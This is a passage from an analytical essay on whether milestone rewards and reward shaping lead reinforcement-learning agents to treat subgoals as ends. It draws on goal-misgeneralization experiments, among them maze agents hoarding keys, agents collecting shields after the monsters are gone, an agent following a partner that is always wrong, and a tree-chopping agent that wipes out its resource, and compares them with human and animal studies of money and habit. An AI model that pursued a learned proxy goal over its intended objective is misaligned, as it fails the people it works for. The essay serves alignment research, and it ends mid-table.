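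*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), from the same line of work, presents ADOPS, a method that doesn't require bonuses to cancel out completely. It uses the learner's value estimates to check whether a bonus would make a worse action look better, and adjusts the bonus only as much as needed to prevent that. Bahrpeyma reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, the game with the ladder and the key, ADOPS kept the benefits of exploration bonuses, while agents trained with the earlier corrections did no better than agents without shaping. ADOPS allows many more kinds of bonus, but its guarantee holds only once training has settled on stable policies, and the accuracy of the value estimates limits how good the correction can be.

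A designer can also fade out the shaping rewards. A method from 2015 was meant to convert any reward into a potential-based one, but Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They proposed PIES, which reduces the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training, much like rewarding keys only early in training. This restores the original reward function, but whatever the network learned from the earlier rewards stays in its weights until further training changes it.

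The extensions allow more kinds of milestone reward, including some that the original theorem excluded entirely. But their guarantees are still about which policies are best, or nearly best, for a given reward function.

### What the agent may have learned anyway

Even if a designer does everything correctly, with a potential of 0.5 per key, the right discount and a potential of zero at the end, the theorem only compares the best policies under two reward functions. The agent's behavior in a new maze depends on what its network learned from limited training, and networks that learned different things can perform equally well in the training mazes.

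The agent may have learned to pursue the shaped reward exactly, including the deductions. If so, in a new maze with ten keys and three chests, it would expect to lose the reward for the leftover keys at the end, so it would have no reason to fetch them. The proof doesn't depend on the maze's layout, so it also covers mazes the agent has never seen. An agent that pursued a plain bonus exactly would go for every key it could reach with little effort. Potential-based shaping therefore removes one explanation for hoarding, that the reward function itself rewards it.

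Alternatively, the agent may have learned that keys are good and chests are good, and nothing about deductions. Whether training can rule this out depends on the mazes. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, a competent agent spends every key. With no discounting, each key earns 0.5, each chest earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and nothing is deducted at the end. A reward function that gave 0.5 per key and 0.5 per chest, with no deductions, would produce the same rewards at the same steps. The two functions differ in a maze with ten keys and three chests, where an agent that collects everything gets 3 under potential-based shaping and 6.5 under the simpler function.

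*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses these numbers to divide mazes into two kinds. In most layouts with three keys and ten chests, an agent that wants both keys and chests behaves much like one that wants only chests. The agent that wants both usually makes long detours when there are ten keys and three chests. A network that becomes skilled only in mazes with scarce keys gets almost no evidence about what leftover keys are worth, however carefully the designer has shaped the reward.

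An untrained agent gets some evidence of the deduction early on, because it often runs out of time with a key in its hand and then loses the 0.5 it earned. But the loss may come hundreds of steps after the agent picked up the key, and learning to connect the two is the same credit assignment problem that made milestone rewards attractive. If the agent has no clock, it also can't tell when the deduction is coming. Learning the connection could be especially hard under PBIM, which makes all the deductions on the last step. A network might well learn about the rewards quickly and the deductions slowly or not at all, although nobody seems to have measured this.

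Greater skill wouldn't correct such an error. Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with a systematically wrong learned model of reward, predicting the effects of its actions better only helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### How much a careful reward helps

Potential-based shaping still has an advantage over a plain bonus when some training mazes contain spare keys. In the earlier example, the detour for a spare key cut the return by 0.18. A plain bonus of 0.2 per key shrinks that gap to about 0.02, so training discourages the detour much less. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from both returns and leaves the gap at 0.18. And in the maze with one key and one chest, an agent that pursues only the key gets about 0.13 with the plain bonus but 0 with potential-based shaping.

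Premise 4 of the argument that milestones become ends is that an agent that wants the milestone for its own sake earns about as much as one that wants it as a means. Potential-based shaping weakens the case for this premise because it leaves the difference between their returns the same as it was without shaping, whereas a plain bonus shrinks it. But that difference is already small if spare keys are rare.

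The guarantee also allows several policies to be equally good in training. *EvIL* (2024) expresses the common conclusion that, in theory, such shaping affects only how fast training reaches the optimal policy, not how good that policy is. But when policies tie, a change in speed could affect which one the agent learns. In mazes where the agent always spends every key, it could learn "go to keys, then chests" as a single plan or as two separate attractions. Frequent early rewards for keys might favour the second, even if later penalties cancel them out. This is a guess about neural networks that the theorem neither supports nor rules out.

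There is direct evidence that the reward function doesn't settle such ties. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated an experiment in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Agents usually chose the gem, so they seemed to have learned the colour. But with the same task and reward function, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, could produce an agent that preferred the line.

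More information in training doesn't always help either. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah et al., 2022) points out that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards contain enough information to identify the right one. This can happen whenever an agent with the wrong goal also does well in training. A final deduction for leftover keys would give the network that kind of information, but the network could score highly without using it.

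Langosco and colleagues' maze agents came to pursue keys as a goal even though their reward was unshaped. Potential-based shaping is designed to be equivalent to that unshaped reward, so the same problem can still occur even when the shaping is perfect.

### An experiment that would help

No published experiment appears to have used a devaluation test to compare agents trained with potential-based milestone rewards and agents trained with plain ones. Research on shaping usually measures how fast agents learn and how well they score on the original task, while studies of goal misgeneralization have mostly used agents trained without milestone rewards.

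The comparison would take fairly few resources. An experimenter could train three groups of agents in mazes with scarce keys, one rewarded only for chests, one with a plain bonus for keys and one with potential-based shaping. The learning algorithm would need to respond to all three reward schemes. Once the groups opened chests equally well, the experimenter would run the devaluation test in mazes with spare keys. Each group would need many random seeds, because the colour and shape result suggests that a few runs could mislead.

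If the agents with a plain bonus were the only ones to fetch many more spare keys than the unshaped agents, the bonus's extra return would be the likely cause, and designers could avoid the problem by using potentials. If both shaped groups fetched more, rewarding keys early would seem to have a lasting effect even when the agent later loses that reward. If all three groups fetched about the same number, the scarcity of keys in training would matter more than how the designer rewarded them. Repeating the experiment with spare keys in, say, 1%, 5% and 20% of the training mazes would show how much exposure to spare keys an agent needs before it learns to leave them alone, and whether a plain bonus increases that amount.

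## Does the human love of money support the argument?

Until someone runs that experiment, the most familiar evidence that a means can become an end is people's attachment to money. Like the workaholic in the wiki entry, people are said to want money first for what it buys and later for its own sake, and would then still want it if it bought nothing. Money corresponds to the keys in the maze, and purchases correspond to opened chests.

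The human love of money supports the argument about trained agents only if some people want money even when it is of no use to them, and came to want it because it so often led to other things they wanted. A billionaire who works weekends to earn more isn't evidence of either. More money may still buy the billionaire status or safety, or the billionaire may like the work.

### An old idea about means and ends

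In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that money is at first no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles, but that people associate it with the things it buys, and many come to desire it for itself. His evidence amounts to a rough devaluation test: the desire to own money often keeps growing while desires for the things it could buy fade, as in an old miser with few wants left.

Mill thought the same happens with power and fame. Both give some immediate pleasure, but he thought people become so strongly attached to them mainly because they help people get nearly everything else they want. This resembles premise 2 of the argument, that some subgoals help in a large share of the training tasks.

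Mill was defending the view that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and the miser, who desires money in itself, looks like a counterexample. Mill answered that money has become part of the miser's happiness, since owning it makes him happy and losing it makes him unhappy. G. E. Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903), in the chapter *Hedonism*, that Mill had contradicted himself. If people desire money in itself, then pleasure isn't the only thing they desire.

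The dispute leaves it unclear what has changed in the miser. If owning gold now gives him pleasure, he may resemble an agent whose designer has started to reward keys. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, by contrast, pursued keys although their reward function gave no reward for collecting them. The comparison is inexact, since a person's pleasure may reflect learned value as well as reward. Still, a miser could be doing what rewards him, in which case he is not an example of goal misgeneralization.

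Mill also distinguished this kind of desire from habit. He wrote that people sometimes keep doing things they no longer desire, or desire them only because they are used to doing them. He had no experiments and relied on people's observation of themselves and others. He did not think the process was generally harmful, because he believed people come to love virtue in the same way. Someone who first tells the truth to avoid punishment may end up caring about honesty even when lying would benefit them.

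In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned the idea into a general theory of motivation, arguing that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. In one of his examples, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. In another, a student picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and the subject absorbs him for life. Allport also reported that industrial workers keep up a faster pace after employers remove the special incentives that prompted it. This resembles a case in which a designer fades out a shaping reward and the agent's behaviour continues. However, Allport gave no figures, and the workers may have learned quicker ways to do the job.

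His animal examples look more like habits than goals. Rats that had learned a long route to food kept using it for a while after learning a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher applied an irritating coating to rats' ears twice, four days apart. About a month after the first application, the rats still made many more cleaning movements than untreated rats, although their ears showed no remaining irritation under a microscope. The rats could have done this out of habit, without wanting clean ears for their own sake.

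Allport admitted that an ordinary conditioned reflex dies out without reinforcement. A dog stops salivating at a bell if food no longer follows. His main exceptions were phobias and similar reactions to a single terrible experience, whereas a love of money develops slowly.

William McDougall, another psychologist, had raised a different objection: if a means turns into a motive through use, the most practised skills should motivate people most, but people don't usually walk or get dressed for its own sake. Allport accepted this and narrowed his claim to skills that a person is still mastering. A new driver wants to drive, while an experienced one drives to get somewhere. Allport thought interests such as science and art last because nobody ever fully masters them.

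People could keep wanting money under the narrowed claim because there is always more to get. But an agent that had fully mastered fetching keys should lose interest in them, whereas the argument about training suggests that more reinforcement should strengthen the attachment. Allport's theory therefore supports the argument less than his talk of means becoming ends would suggest.

### Animals that work for coins

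In 1936 John Wolfe published experiments in which chimpanzees worked for poker chips much as they worked for food. They could put the chips into a vending machine to get grapes. They also learned to prefer these chips to brass ones that bought nothing, so they wanted the chips for the grapes.

*Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) recounts the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's view that money gets its power from the variety of things it buys. A chip that buys only grapes should lose its appeal once the chimpanzee is full of them. If the chip also buys water and toys, the chimpanzee will nearly always want at least one of the three. Skinner concluded that such a token keeps its effect whatever the animal lacks at the time. This would make the desire for tokens very steady, but it wouldn't show that the desire could survive if the tokens stopped buying anything.

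A raccoon trained by Keller and Marian Breland looks much more like a miser. The couple trained animals for displays and television, and *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures. They taught the raccoon to earn food by dropping a coin into a metal box. It had trouble letting go of the coin, and would rub it against the inside of the box, pull it out and clutch it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing never earned food, but it got worse over time, and the couple gave up on the display.

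Pigs had similar trouble with large wooden coins. A pig had to carry four or five of them to a "piggy bank" for each reward. At first it did so quickly, but after weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

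The Brelands thought instinct was the cause. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can strip the shell from a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. The animals had drifted from what they had learned towards what their species does with food. This explains why raccoons and pigs treated coins differently, whereas a learned desire to own coins wouldn't explain why the pigs kept dropping them.

Another of the Brelands' displays fits the same explanation. Chickens in a cage pulled a loop to make a toy bat hit a small ball, and got food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball and pecked at it, although they had never been able to reach it before and so had never been rewarded for handling it.

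Learning may still have played a part, since the pigs' trouble began only after long training. Perhaps the coins came to signal food so strongly that the pigs treated them as food. But the rooting came from evolution, and a network that starts from random weights has no such instinct. The Brelands' animals are therefore weak evidence about whether a network would come to pursue a milestone for its own sake.

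### Taking the reward away

Other experiments tested more directly whether a learned response survives the loss of its original basis. In 1972, Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla taught rats to fear a signal by pairing it with a shock. They then paired a second signal with the first, without any shock, and the rats came to fear the second signal too. Finally, Rizley and Rescorla presented the first signal alone until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second.

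The second signal still frightened the rats even though the first signal, which had given it that effect, no longer did. This resembles a key keeping its stored value after someone has emptied the chest. However, fear is a reaction to a signal, and the rats weren't pursuing anything.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat dislike one of the two foods by pairing it with illness, and returned the rats to the lever without giving them any more pellets. Rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than rats that disliked the free food. The rats had apparently been pressing to get a particular food, and stopped wanting to press when they stopped wanting that food. Withholding the pellets during the test served much the same purpose as freezing an agent's weights,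 because it kept the rats from learning during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less when he had spoiled the food after 100 rewarded presses, but that spoiling it made little difference after 500. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a 2011 modelling paper, a long series of studies replicated the effect. But a 2019 review, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, points out that in many other studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training, including a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions that earned different foods.

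Even where the effect is real, Adams's result is evidence of habit. The heavily trained rats pressed a familiar lever in a familiar box, which doesn't show whether they would have found a way round a new obstacle to reach it. The result supports the claim that repeated behaviour can outlast the reason for it, but not the stronger claim that the means has become a goal.

### Trying the same with people

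*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five laboratory experiments in which researchers tried to turn people's actions into habits through long practice, and failed each time. This suggests that practice doesn't form habits in people as easily as it seemed to in Adams's rats.

One possible explanation is that devaluation tests, which make the reward less attractive, aren't sensitive enough to detect habits in people. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used the other standard test, where the experimenter reverses the rule so that responding prevents the reward. In the maze, this would be like attaching a penalty to each key. This test didn't detect habits forming either.

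Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can also mistake a deliberate action for a habit if their experiment doesn't make the reward unattractive enough. Someone who has eaten plenty of crisps may still press a button for more because they would enjoy a few more. The same mistake is easy to make about money. A retired woman who keeps saving may seem to have no further use for the money when she is worried about the cost of a nursing home.

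These failures mean that the rat experiments can't simply stand in for evidence about people, and that the human evidence for even the weaker claim about habit is less secure than the analogy implies. The failures don't show that people lack habits, because no experiment gives anyone as much practice as decades of handling money.

### Tool or drug?

Lea and Webley reviewed what psychologists, economists and anthropologists had found out about money, and compared two explanations of its appeal. In "Tool Theory", people want money only for what it gets them. In "Drug Theory", money also appeals to them directly. It triggers a response that evolved for something else but doesn't provide the original benefit, much as saccharin tastes sweet without supplying the energy of sugar. Lea and Webley concluded that money is both a tool and a drug.

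Their most useful evidence concerns currencies that lose their value, because these are real devaluation tests. People lose interest in such currencies "precipitately", as one would expect if money is a tool. In countries with decades of high inflation, people stopped wanting the local currency but still wanted dollars. The loss of interest is rarely total, though, and there are many anecdotes about people irrationally keeping worthless notes. So most of a currency's appeal seems to disappear with its usefulness, but a small part may remain. An agent with a similar attachment might pick up a useless key directly in its path but wouldn't go far to fetch one.

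Much of the other evidence has explanations that don't require a new terminal goal. People show "money illusion" when they focus on the number of dollars and neglect what the dollars will buy. For example, someone might prefer a 2% raise with 4% inflation to a 2% pay cut with no inflation, although both reduce what they can buy by about 2%. One explanation Lea and Webley cite is that people struggle to think about dollar amounts and buying power at once. That would make the illusion closer to a mistaken belief than to a love of money.

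Lea and Webley also cite a brain-imaging study in which an immediate payment activated regions associated with immediate reward. The payment came as tokens for an online bookshop, so the participants wouldn't receive books for days. They take this as evidence against Tool Theory. But an agent that learns by temporal differences also registers a gain when it picks up a key, well before it opens the chest. The study therefore suggests that people store a value for money, but not that this value would survive if money became useless.

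Misers are better candidates for people who value money for its own sake. Lea and Webley distinguish such hoarding from saving for emergencies or investment. They found little academic support for the broader idea of an addiction to money, but they report that clinical research gives some support to a link between hoarding and obsessive-compulsive disorder. If a disorder causes the hoarding, misers are weaker evidence about what ordinary learning does.

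Drug Theory could be true without supporting the argument about milestones. Lea and Webley trace the direct appeal of money partly to inherited tendencies to enjoy trading and playing with small objects. On that account, people like money because it resembles things they already enjoy, and they could like it even if spending it had never reinforced the desire.

In replies published alongside the article, several writers agreed that money has an appeal beyond what it buys but disagreed about the cause. The cause determines whether anything similar should happen in a trained network.

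| Writers | Where the extra appeal comes from | Would a network trained from random weights share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lea and Webley | Inherited tendencies to trade and to play with objects | Not without something similar built in |
| David Booth; Paul Bouissac | An inherited drive to hoard | Not without something similar built in |
| Ralf-Peter Behrendt | Money brings social status, so it is still a means | Only if the milestone has other uses too |
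| George Ainslie | Money is a scarce prize, so winning it is exciting | Unclear |
| Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe | Value learned through exchange, heightened by scarcity | Possibly, for the learned part |

Booth points out that laboratory rats will hoard even blocks of wood. People also collect things, such as matchboxes, that have never been a means to anything else. If people can become attached to such things, a miser's attachment to coins needn't come from the coins' past usefulness.

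Ascoli and McCabe's reply fits the argument best. They describe two systems that compete to control behaviour. One uses temporal-difference learning to lock in responses to predicted rewards, and they suggest that it may make money act like a drug. The other works towards current goals and may make money act like a tool. They also mention experiments in which people kept trading money as it lost value. But money that is losing value is still worth something, so trading it could be sensible.

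Other critics rejected the distinction between tools and drugs. Gordon Burghardt argued that by these standards a sports car or a fine coat would also count as a drug. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) objects that the two categories are too loose to reveal much about money, because it is unclear how they apply to sex, food and even drugs. Lea and Webley had already conceded that someone could stretch the idea of a tool to cover all their evidence, but in their response they still defended the view that money is both a tool and a drug. Their review lacks the evidence that the analogy most needs, which is a comparison between people for whom money had often led to rewards and people for whom it hadn't, after money had become useless to both groups.

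### People and trained agents

Money is almost always useful, so everyday behavior rarely shows whether anyone wants it for its own sake. The collapse of a currency tests only people's attachment to that currency. People who abandon worthless local notes and look for dollars could want money only for what it buys, or they could want money for its own sake and have switched to a better kind. Similarly, an agent that stops collecting useless keys might still want other resources. A cleaner test would need someone who knew they could never spend money again.

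For the same reason, money is a good model of the resources the argument is about. Premise 4 is the assumption that training, too, seldom penalizes wanting the means for its own sake. The resemblance makes the worry easier to understand, but it doesn't replace the missing test.

People also keep learning. Someone whose banknotes have become void will find out when a shopkeeper refuses them, or may hear the news before trying to spend them. A network with frozen weights and no memory can't learn from either experience. People's quickness to abandon void currencies is therefore reassuring only about agents that can take in such evidence and act on it, and may make the problem look milder than it is for other agents.

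Another difference is that nobody trains people on a fixed reward function. Family and friends may admire a person for being rich, which amounts to a milestone reward for money. In his reply to Lea and Webley, Russell Belk argued that children have no inherent attraction to money and learn to desire it through social rituals. If he is right, some people may love money because others reward them for having it, not because its usefulness alone turned it from a means into an end. An experimenter can check exactly which events earned reward in a maze agent's training, but nobody has such a record for a miser.

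The human evidence supports premise 2 the most. Money and power help people satisfy an unusually wide range of wishes, and Mill was probably right that this is a large part of why people become so attached to them. The animal experiments also support the claim that a learned response can outlast the reason for it, but they don't establish that the means has then become a goal.

There is much less support for premise 5, that nothing else reliably favours an agent that wants the subgoal only as a means. In people, continued experience and an understanding of what money is for both seem to favour treating it as a means. There is also almost no evidence here about whether *rewarding* a milestone makes attachment to it more likely, apart from Allport's brief remark about factory incentives.

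The comparison also doesn't show how often means become ends. Most adults have spent decades getting money in order to get other things they want, which is about as much reinforcement as any subgoal could receive in a human life. If regular usefulness were enough to create a strong attachment, misers should be far more common than they are. Many people may still value money slightly for its own sake, and their ordinary spending wouldn't reveal it.

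## Do trained agents pursue subgoals that have stopped being useful?

An experimenter can run a devaluation test on a trained agent, making a subgoal useless while leaving everything else unchanged. Nobody can do the same to a miser by making money worthless to him without changing the rest of his life.

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) presented its experiments as the first explicit demonstrations of agents that stay competent while pursuing the wrong objective. It is an early version of the paper Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, and already includes the maze of keys and chests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2022) added several cases, two of which involve a means that stops being useful.

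### Spare keys

The maze agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes, each with twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes reversed the ratio, so half the keys had no use. In both sets of mazes, the agent earned reward only for opening chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays the keys an agent holds as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those icons even though there were still unopened chests.

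Koch and colleagues describe the agent collecting more keys than it needed, but they don't count the surplus keys. They plot average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but this isn't a good measure of hoarding. Suppose training has 5 keys and 10 chests, and the test has 10 keys and 5 chests. The agent can open five chests either way. Fetching spare keys first only delays opening the last chest, and such plots usually add up reward without discounting, so the delay alone wouldn't lower the average. The average falls only when a chest stays shut, because time ran out or the agent was stuck under the icons. So the agent collected too many keys and left chests unopened, but we don't know how often it did either.

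Detours also reduced the return less than my earlier examples suggest. Those examples used a discount factor of 0.9, at which a four-step detour for a spare key reduces the return by a third. The real agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999, at which the same detour reduces the return by about 0.4%, and even a 50-step detour reduces it by only about 5%. An agent that cared only about chests would therefore have lost little by making a detour for a key, so training did very little to discourage it.

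### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shields are a better test, because the agent gets less reward if it collects useless ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns 1 for eating an apple and loses 1 if a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no reward.

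Shields are useful while there are monsters. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't reliably outrun them. In one example episode, an agent without a shield lost four points in three steps, then picked up a shield and destroyed a monster with it. The best policy is to focus on shields until the monsters are gone, then on apples.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept going after shields, which left less time for apples. They finished with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps.

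The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at roughly the rate that an agent moving at random would by chance, which suggests that they were just walking over shields on the way to something else.

Each group had ten training runs with different random seeds. The researchers dropped the best and worst run in each group and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. Every run lasted at least 3 billion steps, so the 25-step agents' behavior wasn't just due to too little training. The paper shows the shield and apple counts over the episode only in plots, so I can't say how many extra shields the 25-step agents took.

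Those agents responded to the change to some extent. The paper places their average in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters. That average could mean that all eight agents had a moderate preference for shields, or that a few never stopped collecting them while the rest did. The second possibility is plausible because *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found agents whose preference changed with the random seed alone.

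### Following a guide who is always wrong

The third case comes from an agent that other researchers had built to learn from demonstrations. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world with obstacles, in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present for part of the episode. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

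Following the expert was a means to reward here and was not itself rewarded, although training did include a side task of predicting the expert's position. The test replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

Unlike the maze agents, which had no memory, this agent could remember a route, and its input included its past rewards. In principle, it could have discovered that following was a bad idea. I find this the most convincing of the three cases, partly for that reason and partly because nobody had designed the training to produce the failure.

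But the agent may not have learned to use this evidence, even though it received it as an input. Its training partner was never wrong, so no episode taught it to stop following when the penalties began. Its policy may have relied on partners knowing the way, with no learned response to evidence that they didn't.

| Test | What earned or cost reward | Means that stopped helping | Sign that it had stopped helping | Cost of continuing |
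|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting more keys | More keys than chests | Delay, and sometimes unopened chests |
| Monsters and apples | Eating apples, getting caught | Collecting more shields | No monsters on the grid | Missed apples |
| Coloured spheres | Visiting spheres in or out of order | Following the partner | Penalties shown to the agent | Repeated penalties |

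### Why these subgoals were easy to learn

Koch and colleagues draw on earlier work by Hubinger and co-authors to list conditions that should make an agent more likely to learn a given proxy. The proxy may be simpler than the true objective, or it may give frequent signals where the true reward is sparse. The true reward may also be hard to predict without the proxy, while the proxy itself is easy to predict. They also suggest that when the true reward is hard to predict, a larger network may be *less* likely to learn the proxy, because it can model the true reward better.

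Keys clearly meet the second condition early in training, when the agent picks up keys far more often than it opens chests. The difference shrinks as the agent improves. In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, a skilled agent picks up five keys and opens five chests.

By then, I think the abundance of chests matters more. An agent on its way to the next key tends to run into a chest anyway, so getting better at finding chests hardly raises its reward, and training mostly improves its pursuit of keys. Koch and colleagues describe the result as a policy of collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which earns high reward in those mazes.

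Shields had a similar advantage in the 25-step episodes, because there was nearly always a monster for the next shield to destroy. The agents ate some apples and were rewarded for them, which was enough information to tell apples from shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well.

### Goals, habits and mistakes

Both papers deliberately use "goal" in a weak sense. For Koch and colleagues, an agent has an objective if describing it that way helps predict what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization* likewise doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or desire it. So the experiments show that agents competently did something unhelpful, but not that they had come to treat keys or shields as ends in themselves.

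The agent may have been acting out of habit. It can't have been repeating a memorized route, because the test mazes were new, but it might have learned a general response that also works in new mazes, such as heading for the nearest key along whatever corridor leads there. Such a habit should fail when the agent meets an unfamiliar kind of obstacle, but the test changed the numbers of keys and chests and added no obstacle of that kind.

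The agent's movement toward the icons in the corner suggests a visual mistake. The icons represent keys it already has, so an agent that wanted to have keys would gain nothing by going to them. The behaviour makes more sense if the network was drawn to anything on the screen that looked like a key. It probably had little chance to learn the difference, since keys were scarce in training and an agent that soon used each one would rarely have seen a row of icons. In another of the group's experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem later chose a yellow star over a red gem. An apparent goal of collecting gems or keys may be an attraction to certain colours or shapes.

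This makes it doubtful that the agent values keys for their own sake, at least in the episodes that ended under the icons. The agent still wasted time collecting keys it didn't need.

Collecting extra keys could also have been fairly sensible. In all 100,000 training mazes, another key was worth having. An agent whose only goal was to open chests would have good reason to take a spare if it was slightly unsure whether it would find another chest. With a discount factor of 0.999, a four-step detour is worthwhile if the chance that the extra key opens another chest is above roughly 0.4%. An agent that could see and count everything in the maze should have had less doubt than that, but a network that had never needed to compare the number of keys with the number of chests may not have learned to.

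The agent might also have a reason to keep collecting shields, because the monsters could come back. An experimenter could test this explanation because the game lets the agent hold no more than ten shields. An agent stocking up against future monsters should turn to apples once it has ten, while one simply attracted to shields would keep walking to them.

I doubt that caution explains the anti-expert case. It is reasonable at the start of an episode to trust a partner that has always been right, but the agent kept following after several penalties in a row, when trust was no longer reasonable. The remaining explanations are a habit, a goal of following, or an assumption that the network had no way of revising. For an agent with fixed weights, there may be little difference between the three.

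### Two proxies in one network

A trained agent may not have just one goal or habit, though I have written so far as if it did. One reason to doubt it comes from CoinRun, the platform game in which the agent kept running to the right-hand end after researchers moved the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated this experiment and also tried making the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had apparently been hitting coins by accident.

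The CoinRun agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had a policy that chose its moves and a value estimate that helped train the policy, and the two shared most of one network. The researchers tested what the value estimate depended on by computing how much a small change in each pixel would alter it. The wall at the end of the level had a large influence, while the coin did only occasionally. The resulting maps are fairly crude. They sometimes seemed to show deadly buzzsaws raising the estimate, so the researchers ignored whether each influence was positive or negative.

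When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it. If it had also been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there. They concluded that the value estimate and the policy had learned different proxies, with the value estimate relying on the end wall and the policy on moving right. In training, the wall, the coin and the far right were always in the same place, so neither part had to adjust to the other.

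The agent's goal was moving right if we judge by what it does, but had more to do with the wall if we judge by what it rates highly. Neither answer seems clearly better to me, and there may be no single answer for this agent.

The same split could occur with keys. The value estimate might assign no value to a spare key while the agent keeps fetching it, because the policy doesn't use the value estimate to choose actions. The reverse is also possible. This weakens my earlier suggestion of emptying a chest in view of the agent to see whether its rating of the key drops. A drop would show only that the value estimate reflected the change, so the experimenter would also have to check whether the agent stopped going for keys. The estimate and the behavior are harder to separate in an agent that plans by comparing value estimates, since the estimates directly affect what it does.

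### When the agent keeps learning

The agents in these tests had stopped learning, but *Goal Misgeneralization* includes one experiment in which the agent never stopped. It earned a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down. Its small world started with ten trees, and new ones grew faster when more were standing. When none were left, the chance of a new tree was one in a million per step.

Chopping itself earned the reward, so this isn't a case of a means becoming an end. But chopping faster resembled a subgoal in that it was useful at first and later stopped being useful. While the agent was clumsy, getting faster always raised its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent still wiped out the trees, and further learning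 could not bring them back.

This fits Byrnes's view that continued learning corrects a wrong value function unless the agent does something irreversible first. It also shows how much an agent can lose in the process when it discovers the problem only by experiencing it.

### Nobody rewarded the keys

None of these experiments used milestone rewards, so the results show that an agent can over-pursue a means that was never directly rewarded. They don't show how much a milestone reward would add to that tendency.

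These experiments also don't show how common the problem is. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were deliberately designed to fail. Koch and colleagues claim only that such failures exist, though they argue that failures are likely in more complex tasks too. Later work has started to examine when these failures occur. For instance, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the keys and chests task again to study how the mix of training mazes affects the outcome.

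The monster grid would be a good place to measure the effect of milestone rewards, because agents trained on 100-step episodes already learn to leave useless shields alone. An experimenter could train a second group on the same episodes with a small reward for each shield, remove that reward late in training, and then test both groups on a grid without monsters. If the second group still collected shields faster than an agent moving at random, the milestone reward would have created a tendency to collect useless shields that ordinary training on the task doesn't.

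## Do curricula fix milestones in place or correct them?

Developers have trained agents on long series of milestone rewards, most visibly in the video game Minecraft. A player needs wooden tools to mine stone, stone tools to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. If milestone rewards readily create terminal goals, these agents are a good place to look for them.

### Paying for each step towards a diamond

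Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, trained an agent to fetch whichever of 107 Minecraft items a program requested. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, took a network trained to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos and used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained an agent, DreamerV3, to find diamonds without human examples by learning a model of the game and practising inside it.

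| Project | Milestone reward | Reward for repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
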